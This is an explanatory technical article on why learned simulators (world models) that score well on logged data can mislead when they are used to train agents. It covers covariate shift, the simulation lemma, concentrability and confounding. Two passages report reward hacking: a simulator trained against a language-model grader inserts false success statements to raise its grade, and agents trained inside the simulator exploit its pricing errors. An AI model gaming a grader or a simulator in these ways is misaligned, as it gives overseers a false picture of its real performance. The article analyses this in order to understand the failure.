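# Why a Learned Simulator That Is Accurate on Logged Data Can Fail Under an Agent's Own Actions

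## Learned simulators and how they are validated on logged data

A learned simulator is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment, such as a website, a computer program, a game or a robot's surroundings, will respond to an action. Engineers fit the simulator to recordings of earlier interaction with that environment, then use it mostly to train an agent, a model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. For example, when the agent clicks a button, the simulator produces the page that would follow, without sending the click to the real website. Many papers call such a simulator a "world model".

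Before putting an agent into a learned simulator, builders usually test the simulator on recordings kept out of training, and it often does very well. But the new agent will choose its own actions, and the recordings contain only the actions of whoever was using the environment at the time.

### States, actions and policies

At any moment the environment is in some state $s$. For a shopping site, the state is the page on display, the contents of the cart and the stock in the warehouse. The agent takes an action $a$, such as pressing a button, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is called a transition. A step may also give the agent a reward, a number measuring progress on the task. In text environments, the reward is often 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability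 of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The environment also follows a rule, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody can write down $P$ for a live website, so a learned simulator uses an estimate, $\hat P$, made from recorded transitions. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, adds an estimated reward function and an estimated distribution of tasks to the definition, because an agent needs tasks to practise on and feedback on how it did.

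A rollout is the sequence of actions and responses produced as a policy and its environment alternate until the task ends. A rollout can also run inside the simulator, with $\hat P$ in place of $P$. A policy's value is the total reward it collects in a rollout, averaged over many rollouts, often with later rewards counted for less. The goal of training is to raise this value.

In nearly all text and web environments, the agent sees only part of the environment's state. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the mug that the player needs may be in a closed cabinet, with nothing in the text to indicate it. Simulators therefore usually work from the whole session so far. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), which simulates seven kinds of computer environment, uses a typical definition. The model receives a description of the setting, every earlier observation and action, and the current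 action, and generates the next observation. For ALFWorld, *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gave the simulator a list of what every cabinet and drawer contained, which the agent could not see. Here, "state" means everything the simulator receives apart from the action.

### Why train in a simulator at all

Real interaction can be very slow. Yang gives the example of machine-learning engineering, where a single action may involve training a whole model and take days. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using rewards and needs a great many actions. Real interaction can also do damage. An agent with access to a live user account could move the user's money or do something else that nobody can undo.

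Web agents show both problems. According to *DynaWeb* (2026), a half-trained agent on live websites may buy things by accident, alter accounts or submit data, and pages may change or fail to load for reasons unrelated to the agent. The system replaces most live browsing with a learned model of web pages. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based simulators by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), the model predicts a description of what an action changes, and the system applies that change to the old page instead of generating the new page in full.

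*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the clearest case from games. The researchers trained a simulator of Minecraft on 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, recorded as video, mouse movements and key presses. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning entirely inside that simulator, with a penalty for straying too far from the recorded play, before running it in the real game. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in only 0.7% of episodes, but no earlier agent had done so by learning from recordings alone.

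Agents can still be trained on real systems. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports a web agent that learned by reinforcement learning directly on live websites and set a new best among open-source agents on live-web tests. The Qwen Team say they value simulators for scale and control, rather than for saving money. A simulator can imitate systems that are unavailable for training, and it can be told to create difficulties, such as returning half of a search result so that the agent has to ask again. In their experiments, an agent trained on deliberately awkward simulated searches scored 50.3%, against 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine.

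### The held-out test

The usual way to validate a simulator goes as follows.

1. Someone or something acts in the real environment. The technical name for whatever chose these actions is the behaviour policy, even when it was a person.
2. Software records every transition. The whole collection is the log.
3. The builders set part of the log aside and train the simulator on the rest.
4. For each transition in the part they set aside, they give the simulator the true history up to that point and the action that the behaviour policy took next. The simulator predicts the next state, and they compare the prediction with what the environment really did.

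With $n$ held-out transitions $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$ and predictions $\hat s'_i$, the held-out accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat s'_i = s'_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. People call this a one-step test, because every prediction starts afresh from a real state. Suppose that the simulator gets the cart wrong at the third step of a session. At the fourth step the test supplies the real cart, and the mistake has no consequences. In a rollout the wrong cart would be the input to everything that followed.

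The test also contains only actions that the behaviour policy took, since each $a_i$ is what it did in $s_i$. This remains true when the test runs for more than one step. Hafner and colleagues checked how well their simulator follows the controls by having it generate 16 steps of video after 320 frames of real play and comparing the result with the held-out recording. Its errors could accumulate over those 16 steps, but the key presses still came from the contractors.

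If logged data were split by shuffling single transitions, neighbouring moments from one session would land in both the training and test sets, and a simulator could score well by memorising them. To avoid this, Li and colleagues kept 200 whole games for testing in each of their four interactive environments, and the Qwen Team split training and test data by source. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), which builds its simulator from recorded sessions, includes a separate check on records whose tasks were not used to build it. These precautions guard against memorisation of particular games or tasks, but they don't test whether the simulator stays accurate when a different agent chooses the actions.

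### Whose actions the logs contain

Most logs come from a few sources, including human players, as in the Minecraft recordings, and programs. The survey by Li and colleagues mentions logs from random explorers, and a code-execution simulator that learned from traces of Python programs its builders ran. An automated pipeline has collected more than a million sessions from real websites.

Logged data for language-model agents very often comes from running one capable model on the training tasks. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for all their interactive environments, collecting 40,000 sessions for each of three text games, including ALFWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop, a mock shopping site where an agent searches, browses and buys. They kept failed sessions as well as successful ones to widen the range of behaviour. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash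 to generate its ALFWorld log and Qwen3-VL-32B to generate its log for VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks.

Cleaning narrows the logs further. For VisualWebArena, the researchers filtered out invalid actions and repeated transitions. The Qwen Team removed turns in graphical environments where the screen did not change, because such turns mostly reflected slow systems and would have trained the simulator to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did. Both choices are sensible for predicting successful steps, but an agent early in training produces many invalid actions and clicks that do nothing, and the cleaned logs contain few examples of how the environment responds to them.

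The actions in the test set also come from particular agents. In the text-based environments of the Qwen Team's benchmark, two Claude models produced every recorded action, while the agents the team later trained inside the simulator were Qwen models.

### How good the scores look

A learned simulator can score very high on the held-out test. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the GPT-4o sessions. Given a real history and the next action, it exactly reproduced the next state and reward 99.87% of the time in ALFWorld and 79.05% of the time in WebShop. The ALFWorld result is about one error in 770 steps, and they capped sessions at 50 turns. Much larger models given only instructions and three worked examples reached at most 77.04% in ALFWorld and 66.09% in WebShop.

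The simulator was more accurate on ALFWorld than on WebShop because ALFWorld follows a short list of rules and the simulator was given every object's location at the start. WebShop's search results depend on a product catalogue that the simulator never receives, so it has to guess which products a query will return, and exact matching gives no credit for a sensible guess. Accuracy on WebShop improved with more data up to about 70,000 sessions, while accuracy on ALFWorld levelled off at around 20,000.

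Exact matching is too strict for many environments because two differently worded pages can mean the same thing, so researchers have tried several softer scores. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts a prediction as correct when its meaning is close enough to the real next state, and tests this on 512 unseen samples per benchmark. *R-WoM* (2025) uses an even looser test, in which the model picks the true next observation from two candidates. The other candidate is the most similar-looking observation from the same session. Models exceed 75% on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

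The Qwen Team had a second language model grade each prediction against the real output for format, factual correctness, consistency, realism and quality. Across 2,170 recorded turns, their best simulator scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. These scores are average grades, not percentages of correct predictions. When the team used a grader of this kind as a training signal, the simulator began to insert statements that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, which raised the grade without improving the prediction. The team countered this partly by mixing in checks that a program could verify.

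The scores measure quite different things, so a number from one can't be compared with a number from another. Each is still informative. The Qwen Team trained the same agent in two simulators, which scored 58.71 and 50.81 on their benchmark. On a test of everyday digital tasks, training in the higher-scoring simulator raised the agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7, while training in the other raised it only to 66.7. Two simulators are a small sample, but a model that predicts recorded steps badly seems unlikely to be useful for training an agent.

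### A shopping site

Suppose an online shop builds a simulator of its site to train an agent that will place orders for customers. The log consists of sessions by an earlier agent, which habitually searched, opened a product page, pressed "Add to cart" and went to the checkout. When a customer wanted two of something, the agent pressed the button twice. The cart page has a box for typing a quantity, but the earlier agent almost never used it.

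The simulator learns to predict the effects of adding an item to the cart very well. It puts the right product in the cart, raises the subtotal by the right amount, and lists the right items on the checkout page. The held-out sessions come from the same agent as the training sessions and consist almost entirely of these steps, so the simulator's measured accuracy is high, and the measurement is correct.

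The new agent types quantities into the cart, either because typing a 3 is quicker than pressing a button three times or because a customer asks it to cut an order from five lamps to two. On the real site, a new quantity changes the price of that line, a zero removes the product, and a number above the stock level brings up a warning. The log contains almost no examples of these cases. The simulator will still produce a page that looks like a cart, but it may show the new quantity with the old subtotal.

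It might also be correct, because learned simulators do sometimes extrapolate. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of their simulator on Minecraft video that included the players' controls only for the game's ordinary world. In the game's two other dimensions, which it had seen only as video without controls, it closed 76% or 80% of the gap between a simulator trained without any controls and one trained with all of them, depending on the measure of image similarity. A language model trained on a large part of the web may likewise predict fairly well what a quantity box does. But the shop cannot tell from held-out accuracy, because the sessions used to measure it contain almost no quantity edits. A simulator that handles those edits perfectly would score nearly the same as one that ignores them.

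The site is the same for the old agent and the new one, but the mix of actions has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. A simulator's reported accuracy therefore depends on whose actions it was tested on. The shop has measured accuracy on the old agent's actions, but it is about to train the new agent.

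## Why a low error on the log does not carry over to another policy

The shop's simulator has one error rate for pressing "Add to cart" and another for typing a quantity, so its average error depends on how often the agent does each.

### Occupancy and the two averages

Researchers describe how often a policy meets each situation by its occupancy. For a policy $\pi$ acting in the real environment, the occupancy of a state-action pair is

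$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each step has 90% of the weight of the one before, and the weights over an endless rollout sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, which researchers call the effective horizon. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front makes the occupancies of all pairs sum to 1. Occupancy depends on both the policy and the environment, because the pages an agent reaches depend on how the site responds to its actions.

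Let $e(s,a)$ be the probability that the simulator's prediction is wrong for a given pair, and write $\beta$ for the behaviour policy. Two averages follow:

$$E_{\text{log}} = \sum_{s,a} d^{\beta}(s,a)\,e(s,a), \qquad E_{\text{agent}} = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

One minus the held-out accuracy estimates $E_{\text{log}}$, but the builders want to know $E_{\text{agent}}$. The error $e(s,a)$ is the same in both sums and only the weights differ, which is exactly covariate shift. Here $d^{\beta}$ is the mix of state-action pairs in the log, which counts every recorded step equally, without discounting.

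Training reduces a simulator's average error over the log, so it improves the simulator most where the log has most data. The choice of data therefore matters, even though the environment's rule $P$ is the same for both agents. DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023), who trained agents to imitate experts inside a learned simulator in *DITTO*, argue that recordings from policies of any quality will serve to build one, since it only has to predict transitions. That would be right if training produced $P$ itself, but it produces an approximation. Control engineers have long known that such an approximation can fail under a new policy. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter model fitted to flights close to the desired path, for instance by watching an expert. The model can have a small training error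 and still be bad in the regions where the learned policy then takes the helicopter.

### An example with two actions

Suppose that the shop's customers need only two actions: A, pressing "Add to cart", and B, typing a quantity. The log is 99% A and 1% B. On every page, the simulator is wrong about A 1% of the time and wrong about B 60% of the time. Its error on the log is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.0159,$$

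so its held-out accuracy is 98.4%. A new agent that chooses B half the time meets an error of

$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.305,$$

an accuracy of 69.5%. The gap grows with the length of the rollout. If errors on different steps are independent, the chance of ten steps without one is $0.9841^{10}$, about 85%, for the old agent and $0.695^{10}$, about 3%, for the new one.

If the builders fixed B completely, accuracy on the log would rise only from 98.4% to 99.0%, and if the simulator got B wrong every time it would fall only to 98.0%. Worse, the held-out figure can put simulators in the wrong order:

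| Simulator | Error on A | Error on B | Accuracy on the log | Accuracy for the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every action as A | 0% | 100% | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| The shop's simulator | 1% | 60% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Equally good at both | 2% | 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

A team that chose by held-out accuracy would pick the simulator that is worst for its agent, and it would normally consider 99% an improvement over 98%.

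### From wrong predictions to wrong values

Some wrong predictions, such as the wrong colour for a banner, may not change the agent's reward. The simulator's builders care about how far a policy's value in the simulator, $\hat V^{\pi}$, can be from its value in the real environment, $V^{\pi}$. The standard bound on this gap is the simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces to work by Kearns and Singh (2002) on exploration.

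The lemma measures a simulator's error at a pair by total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P) = \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\left|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right|,$$

which is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they have no outcome in common. For a simulator that always gives one definite prediction, it equals the error rate $e(s,a)$, by a result that Ross and Bagnell prove. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that the simulator gets them right, so that only its next states can be wrong. Then

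$$\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

The proof takes four steps and follows *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026), except that the paper uses occupancies without the factor $(1-\gamma)$.

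1. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the real environment, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V(s')\right]$, and the simulator's value $\hat V(s)$ obeys the same equation with $\hat P$ in place of $P$.

2. Subtract one equation from the other. The rewards cancel. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V(s')$ splits what remains into two parts:

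$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]+\epsilon(s,a)\right],$$

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s').$$

The term $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the error in value from this one prediction. The other part is the original difference, evaluated one step later at a state the real environment produced.

3. Apply the same equation to that later difference, and so on without end. Each round brings another factor of $\gamma$, and the total is a discounted sum of the one-step mistakes along the policy's real rollouts. Averaged over starting states, it is

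$$V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\epsilon(s,a).$$

4. Any value in the simulator lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share of probability from some next states to others can change the average value by at most that share times this range, so $|\epsilon(s,a)|\le \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)$. Putting this into step 3 gives the lemma.

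Step 3 is an exact equation, and *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) gives the lemma in that form. The behaviour policy does not appear in it. The equation weights errors by the target policy's occupancy, so errors at state-action pairs that the target policy never visits have no effect on this difference, while errors at pairs it visits constantly have a large effect, whether or not the log contains those pairs.

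One factor of $1-\gamma$ in $(1-\gamma)^2$ comes from the number of steps at which the agent can encounter an error, and the other comes from how long the consequences can last. The multiplier is 90 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 9,900 at $\gamma=0.99$.

The lemma has several versions, and the differences affect how its quantities can be measured. Kearns and Singh's version required accuracy everywhere. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) requires it only for the policy under evaluation. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the pairs that the policy visits inside the simulator, with a somewhat larger constant. To measure the error in the form proved above, the agent must act in the real environment. For the simulator-side form, the agent can stay in the simulator, but someone must determine what the real environment would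 do in the states the simulator generated, and on a live website there may be no way to set up those states.

### Concentrability

The log provides $E_{\text{log}}$ and the lemma calls for $E_{\text{agent}}$. The usual link between them is a ratio:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)}, \qquad E_{\text{agent}}=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)}\,d^{\beta}(s,a)\,e(s,a)\;\le\; C\,E_{\text{log}}.$$

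$C$ is the concentrability coefficient, the largest factor by which the new policy over-visits any pair relative to the log. (The ratio inside the sum can also serve as an importance weight for reweighting the log itself.) Combined with the lemma, it gives a bound on the value gap that uses only the logged error:

$$\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right|\le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C\,E_{\text{log}}.$$

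In the two-action example, the ratio is about 0.5 for A and $0.5/0.01=50$ for B, so $C=50$. The bound on the agent's error is $50\times0.0159=0.795$, while the true error is 0.305. The bound exceeds the true error because it multiplies every logged error by 50, including the errors on A, which the new agent meets less often than the old one did.

A reader who has only the held-out accuracy and the two policies can calculate a slightly better bound by hand. If all the logged errors came from A, the new agent's error would be 0.8%. If the simulator got B wrong every time, it would be 50.3%. The reported accuracy of 98.4% is consistent with any error between these two values. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a version of the simulation lemma that adds a term for the difference between the two policies instead of multiplying by a ratio. The same approach for error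 rates adds the total variation distance between the two mixes of actions, here 0.49, to the logged error. This gives 50.6%, very close to the worst case of 50.3%.

As B becomes rarer in the log, $C$ grows without limit. When B is one step in a thousand, $C$ is 500. If B never occurs, the log's occupancy for B is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the bound is uninformative. Dann and colleagues call the guarantee void when the data do not cover the states that the policy will visit. The additive bound stays finite, at $0.01+0.5=0.51$, but only because it allows for the simulator being wrong on every B. Held-out accuracy rises to 99% because the test no longer includes the one action the simulator predicted badly. Removing rare or invalid actions from a log can have the same effect.

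The coefficient also affects what can be learned from a fixed log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) that, if the best policy's coefficient is finite, a number of samples proportional to it is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute this coefficient exactly from the data, because its definition includes the unknown best policy. Even a builder who has the target policy does not know its occupancy in the real environment until it has run there.

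### Actions that the log never contains

An infinite coefficient means that the log does not constrain the simulator's behaviour on B at all. If we take any simulator that fits the log and replace its response to B with something else, such as an empty page, its training error and held-out accuracy stay the same, because neither calculation includes a B. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyGoal* that predictors which agree on everything in the training data may disagree on new combinations of state and action. More data from the same policy does not help, and neither does a larger model. The simulator's response to B comes from its architecture, its earlier training and chance.

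One of the simulators that fits the log deserves special attention, because training can easily arrive at it. It ignores the action and predicts what usually happened next:

$$T^{\beta}(s'\mid s)=\sum_{a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(a\mid s).$$

A simulator that ignores the action predicts the average of the environment's responses, weighted by how often the behaviour policy took each action in that state. If the earlier agent always pressed "Add to cart" on a product page, that average is the real response to that button. The simulator predicts a cart page with the new item on it, which is right every time on the log. When the new agent presses "Back" on the product page, the simulator still predicts a cart page with the new item on it.

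The usual training method allows a simulator to predict logged data well without using the action. Simulators of the kind that *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) studies learn to predict a compressed description of the next observation from the history and the action. The objective does not require the model to distinguish the action that was taken from others that were plausible at that point, so where the history already reveals the action, the model can use the history instead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats predictors that deliberately leave out the action as a separate class, of limited use for planning because they average over the behaviour in their data. A simulator that takes an action as input can unintentionally end up with the same limitation.

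Nam and colleagues give an example from Push-T, a standard task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Expert players far from the block nearly always move towards it, so a model can predict the next frame from the position alone. They found that a model trained on these recordings responded weakly to changes of action when the agent was far from the block, and did badly at Avoid-T, where the agent has to steer around the block.

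Both of these failures depend on the state as well as the action. "Back" may be common in the log as a whole but absent on product pages, and only its frequency on product pages matters for predicting what it does there. A log can contain every action many thousands of times and still lack most state-action pairs.

### What the logged actor knew

In the examples so far, $P$ stayed the same and only the frequencies changed. A worse case arises when whoever produced the log acted on information that the simulator does not receive. The relationship that the simulator learns is then not the effect of the action.

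Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a small game. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability one half. It can hug the bear for a reward of 1 if it is a teddy and −0.5 if it is a grizzly, or run away for 0. A model learns to predict the reward from the agent's sequence of actions, without being told which bear appeared. The true average reward for "visit the forest, then hug" is

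$$0.5\times1+0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25.$$

But the agent in the log could see the bear, so it mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. Nearly all the recorded hugs went well, and the model learns that hugging brings a reward close to 1. For example, if the logged agent hugged 95% of the teddies and 5% of the grizzlies, the average recorded reward for a hug would be $0.95\times1+0.05\times(-0.5)=0.925$.

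The difference is between two formulas. Writing $s_1$ for the bear, $a_0$ for the visit and $a_1$ for the hug, the model learns

$$p(r\mid s_0,a_0,a_1)=\sum_{s_1}\frac{p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\beta(a_1\mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'}p(s_1'\mid s_0,a_0)\,\beta(a_1\mid s_1')}\;p(r\mid s_1,a_1),$$

while the effect of hugging regardless of the bear is

$$p(r\mid s_0,\mathrm{do}(a_0),\mathrm{do}(a_1))=\sum_{s_1}p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,p(r\mid s_1,a_1).$$

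The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action independently of everything else. The behaviour policy $\beta$ appears in the first formula and not in the second, so a model that learns the first is correct only for agents that choose as the logged agent did. The bear is a confounder because it influenced both the action and the outcome. Rezende and colleagues then let the agent stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Visiting the forest is worth at most 0.5, even to an agent that always makes the right choice when it sees the bear, but an agent that plans with the learned model expects nearly 1 and goes to the forest.

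Testing on held-out records doesn't reveal this problem, because those records contain the same selective hugging. The problem can occur even when the log contains plenty of hugs and escapes, and more data from the same source doesn't correct it. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version, in which a model learns from hospital records that leaving the hospital makes patients healthier.

In software, the hidden information is usually whatever was not shown on the screen. Suppose the shop's log includes orders placed by staff, who pressed "Charge saved card" only after checking in another system that the card was valid. Charging the card nearly always works in the log, so a simulator trained on the shop pages alone will predict a successful payment even for an agent that never checks the card.

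Confounding is less of a risk when the logged actor was a language model and the simulator receives everything that the model received, because the simulator can then condition on whatever guided the choice. Simulators of text environments that read the whole session so far come close to this. Confounding is a much greater risk with logs of human users, because people know things that no recording contains. For cases in which the builders control the logged agent, Rezende and colleagues propose recording a variable through which the agent's information must pass on its way to the action, and giving that variable to the simulator as well. Alternatively, the builders can log an agent that acts at random. This removes the confounding but takes an enormous amount of data, because a random agent seldom reaches the interesting states.

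### Errors that carry the rollout somewhere new

The calculation of 85% and 3% assumed that errors on different steps are independent, which is optimistic. If the simulator shows three lamps at the price of one, the agent's next action starts from a cart that the real site would never display, so no log of the real site can contain it. Talvitie (2016) warns in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that when a planner chains flawed predictions together, even minor errors can compound until the model is useless for planning.

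The arithmetic of compounding is best known from imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's actions. DeMoss and colleagues summarise an argument that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose that the copying agent makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is in situations that the expert has shown it. A mistake takes it into situations that the expert never showed, and there it may go on failing until the episode ends. A first mistake at step $t$ of a $T$-step episode can therefore spoil $T-t+1$ steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

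$$\varepsilon\,\big(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\big)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, this comes to about 13 spoiled steps, whereas mistakes without after-effects would spoil only half a step on average. The number of spoiled steps grows with the square of the length, just as the bound in the simulation lemma grows with the square of the effective horizon. The lemma treats after-effects as crudely as possible, allowing the simulator's value after an error to be anything between zero and the maximum.

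How much harm an error does depends on whether the simulator recovers from it. If a wrong subtotal on the cart page is followed by the right total at checkout, the error matters little. Talvitie analyses a training method that teaches a model to correct itself after its own errors, and proves a bound that ties the agent's final performance more closely to this ability than to one-step error. A standard held-out test measures only one-step error, so it doesn't show whether a simulator recovers.

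New states also arise without any mistake by the simulator. The agent that types a zero empties the cart, and from then on it sees pages that the earlier agent rarely or never saw. This would be true even if it chose every later action exactly as the earlier agent would have on those pages. A single unusual choice early in a session can therefore move all the later steps outside the log, which is why the averages in the lemma are over pairs of state and action rather than over actions alone.

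### How pessimistic the bounds are

All of these bounds cover the worst case, and a real simulator may do far better. The classic simulation lemma is loose even as a worst-case bound. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 10, yet for the new agent's error of 0.305 the lemma gives a bound of $90\times0.305$, or about 27. Lobel and Parr show where the slack comes from. The standard proof lets the simulator misplace the same share of probability again at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their bound keeps track of how much probability is still in the right place. With correct rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most $e$ in every state, it is

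$$\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

For the new agent, the improved bound is 7.3 out of 10. If the shop used its logged error of 0.0159 instead, it would get 1.3 and conclude that values in the simulator were nearly right. The result still depends on which policy's error goes into the formula. The bound can't be improved without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct an environment and a simulator whose values differ by exactly the amount the bound allows. In their example, the real environment gives a reward forever, while the simulator has some chance at each step of moving to a state that gives none.

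Few environments are that unfavorable. Many errors do not affect the reward, and step 3 of the proof shows that an error matters only if it changes the value of what follows. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that omits only the static predicts observations poorly but still evaluates policies perfectly.

Concentrability is also pessimistic because it treats every state-action pair as unrelated to the others, while real systems have rules that apply in many places. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, point out that in large environments the ratio of occupancies can quickly become so big that the guarantee is empty, and they replace the ratio with conditions that use the environment's structure. In one of their cases, the state has separate parts, and each part's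 changes depend on only a few others. For example, a cart with ten lines and between one and five units on each has $5^{10}$ possible states, nearly ten million, and no log will cover them all. If the site updates each line independently, the log only needs to cover each quantity on each line, which is fifty cases.

Coverage can also be defined by the models' errors instead of by visits. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares several such definitions, all weaker than requiring a bounded ratio of occupancies. The weakest averages over the models that are plausible given the log, while the stricter ones use the worst of those models. As a rough illustration with plain error rates, the new agent's error in the two-action example is about 19 times the logged error, well below the factor of 50 that the ratio of visits allows.

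These results make the reply to the pessimist precise, but they depend on assumptions. Uehara and Sun's guarantee assumes that the true dynamics belong to the class of models the builders consider. It also applies to a learning method that is deliberately cautious about what the log leaves open, not to one that trusts whichever simulator fitted best. The cart needs only fifty cases if its lines are independent. A discount on any order of more than six items breaks that assumption, and the log of an agent that never placed such an order contains no sign of it.

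A simulator built on a large language model can also use its pretraining to predict the results of actions missing from the shop's log. The concentrability coefficient computed from that log doesn't account for pretraining, so it can greatly overstate the risk. But pretraining can supply only what shops usually do, not this shop's own discount rule and stock limits. Nam and colleagues also found that several families of simulators failed consistently on new combinations of states and actions, even though each state and action was well represented in training.

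## How training inside the simulator makes its errors matter more

The calculations so far took the new agent's policy as given. But the shop's builders will produce that policy by training it in the simulator, and training keeps whatever changes raise the simulated reward. The simulator's errors therefore help determine which policy the training produces.

The exact equation behind the simulation lemma shows how. Rearranged, it gives the value that a policy earns in the simulator:

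$$\hat V^{\pi}=V^{\pi}-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\epsilon(s,a).$$

The term $\epsilon(s,a)$ is negative wherever the simulator predicts a better next state than the real environment would give. A policy can raise $\hat V^{\pi}$ by performing better in the real environment, which raises $V^{\pi}$, or by visiting state-action pairs with negative $\epsilon$ more often. Training uses only the total, $\hat V^{\pi}$, so it reinforces both equally. Researchers call the second simulator exploitation, or model exploitation.

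Suppose the shop's simulator usually leaves the subtotal unchanged when the agent types a new quantity, and the reward is higher for cheaper orders. In the simulator, typing a 3 then buys three lamps for the price of one. In the two-action example, the error was 30.5% for an agent that typed a quantity half the time. If training raises that share to 90%, the error rises to $0.1\times0.01+0.9\times0.60=0.541$, or 54.1%. The simulator is unchanged, and its held-out accuracy is still 98.4%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a policy can keep biases of this kind after deployment, when it no longer uses the simulator.

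### Picking the best of many policies

Errors can mislead even when they favour no policy in particular. Take 100 policies that all succeed on half of their tasks in the real environment. Suppose that the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10. The average of the 100 estimates will be close to 0.50, which is correct. But the highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking policy will have a simulated success rate of about

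$$0.50+2.51\times0.10\approx0.75.$$

The expected highest estimate rises from 0.65 when the builders compare ten policies to 0.82 when they compare 1,000, but the winning policy's real success rate is still 0.50.

Real policies differ in quality, so choosing the one that looks best in the simulator usually brings some gain. If the true success rates also vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best-looking of 100 policies will have a success rate of about 0.85 in the simulator and about 0.68 in reality, so half of its apparent improvement is error. That share grows as the policies become more alike. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of only 0.03, as they might late in training, about 92% of the apparent improvement is error.

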